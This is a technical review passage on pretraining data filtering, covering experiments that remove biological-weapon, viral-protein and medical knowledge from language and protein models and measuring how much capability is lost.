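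Even the reduced sets identified people worryingly well. The movement data came from four people, so a random guess would be right about a quarter of the time, but the second model was right two thirds of the time. Shaowang and colleagues could reduce this to 26%, close to chance, only by letting the accuracy of the main task fall to 43%. In the IoT-23 data, the number of packets sent was enough on its own to pick the right "user" among 31 about 70% of the time. The users there are blocks of internet addresses, and if one block produced most of the traffic, a model could achieve part of that accuracy by always guessing that block. The researchers also assumed that the attacker uses the same type of model as the service, so a better-equipped attacker might do better.

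Video illustrates why what is deleted matters more than how much. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) altered surveillance footage in several ways and tested how well a system could still detect unusual events. They then applied the same alterations to a separate set of clips and trained another model to recognize private attributes, such as skin tone and gender. The table gives their detection results for one of three surveillance datasets. Guessing would give a detection score of 50.

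| Alteration | Detection score | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 70.2 |
| One frame in five | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| One frame in ten | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Resolution halved | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| People blacked out | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 |
| One frame in five, people blurred | 73.9 | 61.4 |

Using one frame in ten reduced leakage by only two points, since a single frame shows someone's skin tone as well as ten do. Removing the background was the worst choice. Detection fell to chance because the system lost the context it needed to recognize an unusual event, and leakage barely changed because the people were still visible. Blurring the people reduced leakage much more and lowered detection accuracy much less. Aslam and colleagues prefer to combine blurring with using one frame in five.

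The leakage scores are still high in absolute terms, even with the people blacked out. Some of that may reflect how common each attribute is, because even a model that guesses gets above zero on this type of score. The leakage figures also come from different clips, so they may not match what real surveillance footage would reveal.

### Why this does not carry over to language models

For small predictive models, removing or coarsening features can reduce surplus inference. The first reductions often lower accuracy very little because they affect features the task never needed, such as ancestry in the job predictions. Accuracy drops more when the same features serve both the task and the unwanted inference, and the organization then has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

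All of this requires data with columns. If the hospital drops the smoking column, it knows which cells to delete and can measure what the remaining columns still reveal. In a corpus of text, the same fact may appear as a diagnosis, a joke about cigarettes or a complaint about the smell of someone's coat, and the developer would have to find every passage that implies it. Staab and colleagues confined their method to tables and left text and images to future work. Ganesh and colleagues did include a collection of newsgroup posts, but classifying posts is a single task with a known set of answers.

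A language model has no such single outcome, because it has to predict every token. Inferring that a character smokes helps it predict what she takes out of her pocket. An inference that the hospital's model wouldn't need therefore helps reduce the language model's training loss. A developer can still decide that the inference is unwanted, but can't discover this by checking whether the loss stays the same without it.

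The limit on what a model can infer also depends on controlling its inputs. The hospital's model accepts only the features on its form, so removing the postcode field stops anyone from giving it a postcode. Users of a language model can type in anything, including the postcode, and the model can combine it with what it learned from the rest of its training data. The inequality at the start of this section still applies, but $X'$ now includes anything a user might write, which a developer can't limit by editing the training data.

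Searching for the smallest adequate dataset would also be impractical. Ganesh and colleagues repeatedly trained small models to find out which cells mattered, but a developer can't repeat pretraining for every candidate corpus. Developers therefore filter by subject instead, then check what the model has failed to learn.

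## Leaving whole documents or sequences out of pretraining

Researchers can measure a filter's effect by training two otherwise identical models, one on the full corpus and one on the same corpus without the forget domain. If the models differ by more than training runs usually vary, the filter caused the difference.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left whole documents out of the pretraining data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone develop a biological weapon. To avoid working with truly dangerous material, they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by subject experts. Its questions, on topics such as virology and genetic engineering, are harmless in themselves but stand in for knowledge that a weapons developer might need. According to EleutherAI's blog post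 about the project, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, few people had tried this before because pretraining is expensive, and the companies that can afford it have commercial and legal reasons not to describe their data.

### Finding the documents to remove

The corpus contained about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens. Each model then trained on another 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, a final part of pretraining when developers use better and more specialized text. Running even a small language model over all this text takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers began with a list of keywords.

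The WMDP test comes with 24,453 scientific papers containing the kind of knowledge it covers, and 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the risk-related papers, then confirm that each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if risk-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The final list has 6,178 terms, including some ordinary ones such as "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "immunosuppressive therapies". A document with two or more of these terms counts as suspect.

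Among documents with known labels, the list flagged 98% of the risk-related ones, but only 44% or 58% of the documents it flagged were risk-related, depending on the test set. To avoid discarding the rest, the researchers trained a classifier, a small language model that estimates the probability that a flagged document is risk-related. The expert-labeled examples were nearly all scientific papers, which are a small part of the web, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. They also set a very low threshold, rejecting a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, or about 1%.

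The "strong filter" uses only the keyword list and removes every document it flags. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 35 million, and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" does the same in pretraining, but during annealing it keeps flagged documents that pass the classifier, so it removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The documents that passed replaced the removed ones, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models, which had fewer documents, trained on some of them twice.

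Filtering was cheap compared with training. One training run took

$$C = 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.50 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

arithmetic operations. The factors are the operations per parameter and token, which the researchers measured, the number of parameters, and the number of tokens. The most expensive version of the filter, with the classifier working in both phases, needed $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% as many. (This leaves out the keyword search, which ran on ordinary processors.) About two thirds of the filtering cost went into labeling and rewriting examples for the classifier. A developer has to do that only once, so the percentage would probably be lower for a bigger model.

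### Rebuilding the test

The unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the model with the strong filter answered 39.9%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter seems to have removed nearly half of the model's knowledge. But WMDP-Bio scores don't depend only on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, which is better than either filtered model.

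The researchers then showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. The models still chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Three models guessing independently would all be right about one time in 64, or on about 20 questions. The researchers dropped the 405 questions and kept the other 868.

They also made an answer-only version, in which the model never sees the four options side by side. For each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$, they calculate

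$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. The model passes if the correct answer has the highest score. Dividing by the length keeps long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the alternatives, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

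The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version of the test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions, multiple choice | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Answer-only, 1,076 questions | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

The unfiltered model scores 18 points above chance on the 868 questions and the filtered models score 9 or 10 points above it, so filtering removes about half of the advantage over guessing. On the answer-only version, filtering removes almost all of it. Scores from random guessing on 1,076 questions typically vary by about 1.3 points, so a score of 24.4% or 26.8% could easily be due to chance.

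The multiple-choice result probably overstates the filtered models' knowledge. Only the questions that all three models guessed correctly were dropped, so those that two of them guessed remain, and a model with some general knowledge of biology can rule out an option or two. The answer-only version might miss partial knowledge, though, because it is so hard that even the unfiltered model gets only 36.3%. It seems that the filtered models can't produce most of these facts but can sometimes recognize them.

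Filtering lowered scores on the guessable questions by 17 to 24 points, which is odd because other models could answer them without reading the question. Spotting a plausible answer apparently also requires some knowledge of biology, and the filtered models have less of it.

Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that the filters removed practice material, leaving the models worse at multiple-choice tests in general. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that the keyword list caught. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

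One remaining weakness is that the filters closely match the test. The researchers built both the keyword list and the classifier from the WMDP papers, some of which were also used to write the WMDP questions. A developer guarding against an actual threat would have to decide which documents matter without knowing what an attacker will ask, so the filter would probably miss more.

### What else the filtered models lost

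O'Brien and colleagues used four standard tests to look for other damage. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, LAMBADA requires predicting the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag requires choosing a plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
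| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Average | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is weak evidence of improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.9 on LAMBADA and 45.7 on MMLU, so these measurements are too imprecise for a difference of a point or two to mean much.

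The filters achieved this despite removing a lot of harmless text. Random samples of what the weak filter removed include a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a canceled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Most of its removals from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were probably mistakes. EleutherAI argues that if a model can do without roughly a tenth of its corpus, and most of that tenth is harmless, developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. This is convincing for developers with text to spare, but less so for those who already use all the good text available and couldn't replace what they removed.

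A more selective filter seems to work about as well. The model trained with the classifier in both phases scored 35.3% on the 868 multiple-choice questions and 25.7% on the answer-only version, and it averaged 57.4 on the general tests. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. Unfortunately, they left this model out of their comparison of the filters. Its scores would help show how little text a developer has to remove.

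The general tests also provide little information about subjects that border on the forget domain. The researchers scored high school and college biology separately, but they left virology and medical genomics out of that score because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. A low virology score would be good for safety but bad for medical research, and no test can settle which matters more.

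### How a fall of 2.9 points becomes 33%

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a similar experiment with a wider forget domain, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, first compared ways to detect harmful documents. The method that needed the least compute searched for names from a list. Another used a "canary" model that had specialized in harmful documents. If the canary predicted a text much better than an ordinary model did, the text was probably harmful.

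The most accurate method, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content and having it judge each document, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and a perfect classifier scores 1. But running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, that reached 0.94.

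They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. To give both the same number of examples, they drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it. They report this as a relative reduction of 33%, which comes from measuring both scores from the 25% that guessing gives:

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

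The filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its score was 2.9 percentage points lower, a drop of about 9% from the unfiltered model's score.

Subtracting the 25% makes sense, because a model that knew nothing would still get a quarter of the questions right. But when both scores are close to chance, small errors change the ratio a lot. Each score has a stated margin of 0.4 points. If the unfiltered score were really 33.3% and the filtered one 31.2%, the reduction would be 25%. If they were 34.1% and 30.4%, it would be 41%.

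The same calculation gives a reduction of 46% for O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter on the full multiple-choice test, and about 100% on the answer-only version. The comparison is rough, partly because Chen and colleagues' test also covers weapons other than biological ones. Their unfiltered model also scored only 33.7%, well below the 46% that someone could get on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. Chen and colleagues do not describe removing guessable questions, and they give the model's size only as "medium". Their experiment is good evidence that filtering has some effect, but the size of the effect may not carry over to a more capable model, because theirs had so little of this knowledge before filtering.

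The filter did little damage to other capabilities. Chen and colleagues tested the models on MMLU as a whole, its chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, and predicting prose and code. None of these results got significantly worse at the threshold they chose, though the mathematics results were noisy, with some thresholds appearing to help and others to hurt. An overly aggressive filter mainly risked removing ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge. A developer can move the threshold to trade some of that knowledge for a larger drop in performance on the weapons questions.

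Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the judgments of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although Sonnet was the most accurate judge, the score on the weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. The researchers suspect that the model-written documents they had used to measure accuracy were too different from real web pages. So a developer can't rely on a classifier's accuracy on labeled examples to predict what a filter will do, and has to train a model on the filtered data to find out.

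### Proteins come with labels

Protein databases usually record which organism each protein comes from, whereas a text filter has to infer what a document is about. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to remove viral proteins from the pretraining data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting hidden amino acids from the ones around them. Biologists can then use it for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein.

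The researchers trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used family. Of the 1,196 models covered in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, about one in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and ESM-2 is by far the most common starting point. Developers usually release such models with open weights. Some developers have cited data filtering to justify this, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the study by the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that helped carry it out.

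Maiwald and colleagues compared four filters. Each removes everything that the narrower ones remove, and more.

| Filter | What it removes | Sequences removed | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect humans, other animals, plants or fungi | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 1 | All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
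| Tier 0 | All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. At every size up to 650 million parameters, they trained one model without a filter and one with each of the four filters. At 3 billion parameters, they trained only the unfiltered, tier 1 and tier 0 models.

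One measure was the loss on viral proteins that no model had trained on. Another was the rank correlation between each model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements. This correlation is 1 if the predictions and measurements put the mutations in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows how the tier 1 models differed from the unfiltered models of the same size.

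| Parameters | Change in loss on viral proteins | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 |

The loss is in nats (natural-logarithm units), so an increase of 0.173 means the model typically assigns the correct amino acid about 16% less probability ($e^{-0.173} \approx 0.84$). The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only for the two largest sizes.

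On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any size and the rank correlation by less than 0.009. This comes very close to meeting the condition in the first section, since $L_{\text{forget}}$ is clearly higher and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is almost unchanged. In a third test, models predicted which distant parts of a folded protein touch each other. The 3-billion-parameter model with the tier 1 filter lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on the others.

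The filtered models still improved on viral mutations as they grew, but much more slowly. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 in rank correlation and the tier 1 models gained 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the gains were 0.232 and 0.231. The larger unfiltered models learned about viral proteins largely from viral data, but didn't depend on that data to learn about other proteins.

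Wider filters remove more of the capability, but with sharply diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter (tier 3) removes about one sequence in 900 and raises the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. The wider tier 0 filter removes 42 times as many sequences but raises the loss by 0.161 nats, only 1.6 times as much.

### Most of the loss is in one virus family

The increase in loss is very uneven across virus families, which the averages don't show. In the 3-billion-parameter model with the tier 1 filter, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounts for about 77.5% of the increase across the families with enough test sequences to judge.

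The average drop of 0.124 in rank correlation is also spread unevenly over the 31 sets of laboratory measurements. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 on the six sets that concern Retroviridae, which account for more than half of the total drop. Without them, the average drop would be about 0.07.

Retroviridae is also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues can be confident that the mutation predictions got worse. The drop for Flaviviridae is 0.294, but with only three sets of measurements, the confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.614 to a gain of 0.025. For Orthomyxoviridae, which includes the influenza viruses, the drop is only 0.018 over nine sets.

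A likely reason is that the unfiltered models were much better at predicting Retroviridae than any other virus family. Across families, filtering tended to reduce performance most on those that the larger unfiltered models predicted best. If a model has learned little about a family, removing that family's data can't make its predictions much worse. For safety, a small drop is hard to interpret, because it might mean either that the model was never much use for that family or that it can still rely on what it learned from other proteins. The two would call for different responses.

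When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter models, performance on the remaining families was mostly unaffected. The apparent exceptions were concentrated in families with few test sequences, where the estimates are unreliable. This precision helps biologists who need the model for other viruses, but it also means that a developer who forgets to exclude a dangerous family gets little protection from removing related ones. Filtering text may be less precise, since a paper about one virus often explains methods that also apply to others.

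The exact numbers are uncertain. Maiwald and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per combination of model size and filter, so they couldn't measure how much identical runs would differ. They also stopped after 150,000 training steps, while the original ESM-2 models had 500,000. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have produced a larger effect.

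Developers of other biological models had already adopted this kind of filter. The training data for ESM3-open, another protein model, exclude a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made its predictions about viral mutations much worse but did little harm to its other predictions. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Maiwald and colleagues point out that Evo 2 has no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how well it would have handled those viruses had they been included.

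### From test scores to harm

None of these experiments measures whether a model could help someone cause harm. WMDP-Bio tests factual recall, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that actual biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools to complete a long task. A model that fails the test might still be useful to someone who already has the facts and needs help organizing the work, while one that passes might be of no practical use. The protein results are even harder to interpret because no benchmark yet relates a drop in rank correlation to a reduction in biological risk.

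This gap is a general problem in the field. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests of AI models are from an estimate of real-world risk. Some developers now use more demanding tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether a model could predict the results of unpublished experiments and carry out a simulated laboratory workflow. Measuring how much filtering lowers scores on tasks like these would be useful, but the models in the filtering experiments are too limited for the tests to reveal much.

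The language models are also far smaller than frontier models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. That model scores below other open models of similar size, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gets 72.4%. They tested their models on short answers and never trained them to follow instructions or to reason through problems at length. Their filtered models could still use biological information when a passage in the prompt supplied it.

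Filtering could work better or worse on larger models. The protein results suggest that a larger model loses more when a developer leaves documents out, because it learns more from each document. But a larger language model may also be better at working out the missing facts, an ability that predicting amino acids does not test.

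## Removing single words and phrases, and the effect of scale

A filter that works on whole documents must discard a page's harmless sentences along with the harmful ones, or keep both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured this problem in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, with medicine as the forget domain. Their document classifier labeled 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were about medicine. Only about 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens. A document filter would therefore discard as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leave medical phrases in many of the pages it kept.

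Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove because the models they trained, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, are too weak to show dangerous capabilities but do learn some medicine. They wanted the models to keep biology, a neighboring subject. The border between the two is partly a matter of definition. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, but not public health, psychiatry or pregnancy.

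### Skipping a word or hiding it

Take the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter after lunch", and suppose a classifier has flagged "insert the catheter" as medical. In ordinary training, the model's errors on every token change its weights. Loss masking ignores the errors on flagged tokens. The training loss becomes

$$\ell = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $p$ is the probability the model gives it, and $m_t$ is 0 for flagged tokens and 1 for all others. The model gets no practice at producing "catheter" here. But it still reads the word and can use it to predict "after lunch", so it may learn a little about catheters anyway.

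The other method, removal, prevents that. It ignores the same errors and also replaces every flagged token with a placeholder, so the model reads "The nurse will ■ ■ ■ after lunch". The drawback is that the model has to learn English from incomplete sentences that make less sense.

### Labeling the tokens

Labeled documents are easy to find or generate, but labeled tokens are not. Rathi and Radford got theirs from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of separate signals, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They applied one to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One of its signals responds to health information in general, and another to research data about a single drug. The labeling took three steps:

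1. One language model describes in words what each signal responds to, and another picks out the descriptions that concern medicine. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical signals.
2. A token counts as medical if at least two of these signals are unusually strong there (four standard deviations above their average).
3. A token next to a medical one also counts if at least one of the signals is active on it at all. This step repeats until nothing changes.

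The second step requires two signals, which excludes tokens that trigger only a vague signal about health. The last step extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Running Gemma over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used it to label a sample, then trained a classifier that needs much less compute on 8.2 million tokens from that sample. Whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security may depend on the words that follow, which an ordinary language model has not processed yet. The researchers therefore trained two small language models, one processing text left to right and the other right to left, and fitted a linear classifier to the internal states of both. With two models of 61 million parameters, this reached an F1 score of 0.880 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for the same kind of classifier on ModernBERT-large,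 a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters. The final version used larger models and reached 0.894.

### Reading a slowdown off a loss curve

To say how much medicine a filtered model has failed to learn, Rathi and Radford compare it with unfiltered models that had less training. If a filtered model trained with $C_f$ arithmetic operations has the same medical loss as an unfiltered model trained with $C_b$ operations, the compute slowdown is $C_f / C_b$. (The paper's appendix prints this fraction the other way up.)

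For example, suppose that the medical loss of unfiltered models follows the invented curve

$$L(C) = 4\left(\frac{C}{10^{18}}\right)^{-0.05}$$

This gives a loss of 4.00 at $10^{18}$ operations, 3.57 at $10^{19}$ and 3.18 at $10^{20}$. Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with $10^{20}$ operations and measures a medical loss of 3.57. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with $10^{19}$ operations, so the slowdown is 10 and, for medicine, the filter has wasted nine tenths of the computing power.

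In the largest models, token removal slowed learning by a factor of more than 7,000, and document filtering by a factor of about 30. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, as with the protein models in the previous section. Filtering also has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training made loss masking about ten times less effective.

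The gap between 30 and 7,000 looks bigger than it is, because loss falls so slowly with compute. On the invented curve, a slowdown of 30 means a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7,000 means a loss 56% higher. The larger figure is also rather imprecise. These models train on a number of tokens proportional to their size, so the compute grows roughly with the square of the parameters, and the smallest unfiltered model used about

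$$\left(\frac{61}{1816}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{890}$$

of the compute of the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 lies well beyond that, so Rathi and Radford probably had to extend the curve past its last measured point. What doesn't depend on the extension is that the largest model with token removal predicted medical text worse than an unfiltered model with a thirtieth of its parameters.

Even that may underestimate what the model knows. Token filtering directly prevents a model from learning to predict medical words, so it will assign them a low probability even if it has some idea what they mean. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the loss favors their method for this reason, which is why they also asked the largest models questions.

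### Botulism and social media

After some extra training on general multiple-choice questions, both the token-filtered models and the document-filtered model scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The token-filtered models were somewhat weaker on the licensing exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. Scores this close to chance can't show which filter works better.

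The researchers then gave the models common health questions from web searches and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. The figures in the paper don't agree. According to the text, token filtering makes the answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent. According to the chart's caption, the reductions are "up to" 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. "Up to" might explain the difference in correctness, if one of the two token methods did more damage than the other, but not why the caption's figure for relevance is smaller. Such factors are fragile anyway, like the relative reductions in WMDP scores near chance. If only two answers in a hundred are correct, two more correct answers would halve the factor.

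When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model still connected botulism with food but attributed it to Salmonella and fungal toxins. The model with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the model with removal gave an answer related to cell division.

Outside medicine, the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in the other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed to compare the two kinds of filter at equal strength. For any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models did better in biology than the document-filtered ones.

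An independent experiment had less favorable results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on the same corpus with both kinds of filter and measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. The table shows how much each filter raised this loss.

| Parameters | Medicine, document filter | Medicine, token removal | Biology, document filter | Biology, token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
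| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 | +0.49 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 | +0.30 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 | +0.40 | +0.72 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 | +0.44 | +1.01 |

Token removal did about twice as much damage to medicine as document removal, but also about twice as much to biology. The ratio of medical to biological damage was nearly the same for both filters at every model size, so token removal was stronger here but not more selective. This doesn't refute the earlier comparison, because Glarou and Jaggi did not train a model with a document filter strict enough to do the same damage to medicine as token removal, and such a filter might have damaged biology even more.

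The table also shows no clear growth with model size for document filtering. For token removal the damage does grow, but the largest model had a stricter filter, which hid 20% of the tokens instead of 15%. (A constant gap in loss can still mean a growing compute slowdown, since the curve gets flatter.)

### Teaching a filtered model to decline

A model that says social media causes botulism would not help a poisoner, but it could mislead a patient, so a developer would prefer that it decline the question. But a model may have to know a subject to recognize questions about it. Earlier research on toxic language suggests this, because models that saw less of it in pretraining were harder to train to respond to it properly.

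Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions in one sentence and answer everything else normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with loss masking did not show this benefit and refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, although it made this mistake much less when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence.

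Their explanation is that the task is easier than it looks. A toxic sentence consists mostly of words that any model knows, so a model needs experience with toxic text to recognize it. A model trained with removal has hardly ever encountered medical words, so it only has to learn to decline questions full of unfamiliar tokens. This would also explain the weaker result with loss masking, where the model has processed all the medical words during training.

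If that is right, the method can't support a policy that treats closely related subjects differently. Rathi and Radford tested how well simple classifiers could tell neurology from infectious disease using the models' internal states. The classifiers did much worse with the token-filtered models than with the unfiltered one, although they could tell medicine from other subjects about as well. A developer who wants a model to explain vaccines but decline questions about growing viruses would have to separate the two subjects in the filter, because the model won't be able to separate them afterwards.

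For this reason, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) take the opposite approach in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They keep the hazardous sentences, put a marker on them during further pretraining, and then train the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker is present. In models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, this held accuracy on hazardous questions near 18% while preserving 93% of the original model's MMLU performance. But the model still has the knowledge, so if its weights are open, anyone who learns what the marker is could presumably type it in and get answers.

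### Catching everything or keeping what is useful

A filter's threshold sets a tradeoff between recall, the share of the target text that it removes, and precision, the share of the removed text that is target text. At the threshold with the best F1 score, Glarou and Jaggi's document classifier would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. They chose a stricter threshold that caught 99% of the medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical.

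A recall of 99% sounds safe. But suppose that a corpus has 500 billion tokens and 0.1% of them are about the forget domain. That is 500 million tokens, and a filter that catches 99% of them leaves

$$500 \times 10^9 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 5 \times 10^6$$

or 5 million, about as much text as forty full-length books. With the same filter and a corpus ten times as large, 50 million would remain.

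The other kind of error, removing harmless text, matters less when the forget domain is this small. If the filter also flags 1% of the harmless text by mistake, it removes about 5 billion harmless tokens, ten for every target token it catches. Its precision is then 9%, but the developer loses only 1% of the corpus. For medicine, which takes up much more of FineWeb-Edu, Glarou and Jaggi's strict threshold removed a fifth of all tokens. A developer filtering a rare subject can therefore filter much more aggressively than these experiments suggest, provided that the mistakes don't all fall on a neighboring subject such as biology.

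Rathi and Radford measured the damage from label errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. The classifier disagrees with the labels from the autoencoder on 11% of tokens to begin with. If each label then has a 10% chance of being flipped, the error rate becomes

$$1 - (0.89 \times 0.9 + 0.11 \times 0.1) \approx 19\%$$

The first few added errors weakened the slowdown the most, and further errors had less and less effect. Random flips are probably a mild test, because a real classifier is likely to make its mistakes in clusters. It might miss a whole specialty, for instance, or the slang that patients use on forums, and a model could then learn that part of the subject fairly well from the text left in.

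A developer with a poor classifier can still set the threshold low enough to remove nearly all of the forget domain, along with a lot of other text. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can then learn the retain domain from the remaining text, because larger models learn more from each example. In their tests, stricter filters brought the models closer to the ideal of being bad at medicine and good at everything else as the models grew, but they also made the models worse in all areas. The largest model had 521 million parameters, so the claim about very large models is an extrapolation.

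Labels for a dangerous subject may be cruder than the ones for medicine if no existing autoencoder has suitable signals. However, a token classifier can learn from coarse labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, a classifier built on a strong model learned from the labels of a much weaker one. It outperformed the weaker model at classifying tokens but did worse than it on whole documents. The source of the labels is a harder problem. The original ones came from Gemma and Claude, which are far more capable than any of the models in the experiment, but a company filtering data for its most capable model has no stronger model to produce them.

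### What larger models do with the leftovers

If larger models need fewer examples to learn biology from a heavily filtered corpus, they may also need fewer to learn medicine from the medical text that the filter misses, which would weaken the argument for aggressive filtering. GPT-2 was an early example of a model learning from such remnants. Its training documents were in English, but they occasionally contained some French, such as a French saying quoted by an English speaker. Radford and colleagues, who built GPT-2, found in 2019 that it could still produce basic French. A document filter that keeps English pages would let this French through, whereas a token filter could remove it and keep the rest of the page.

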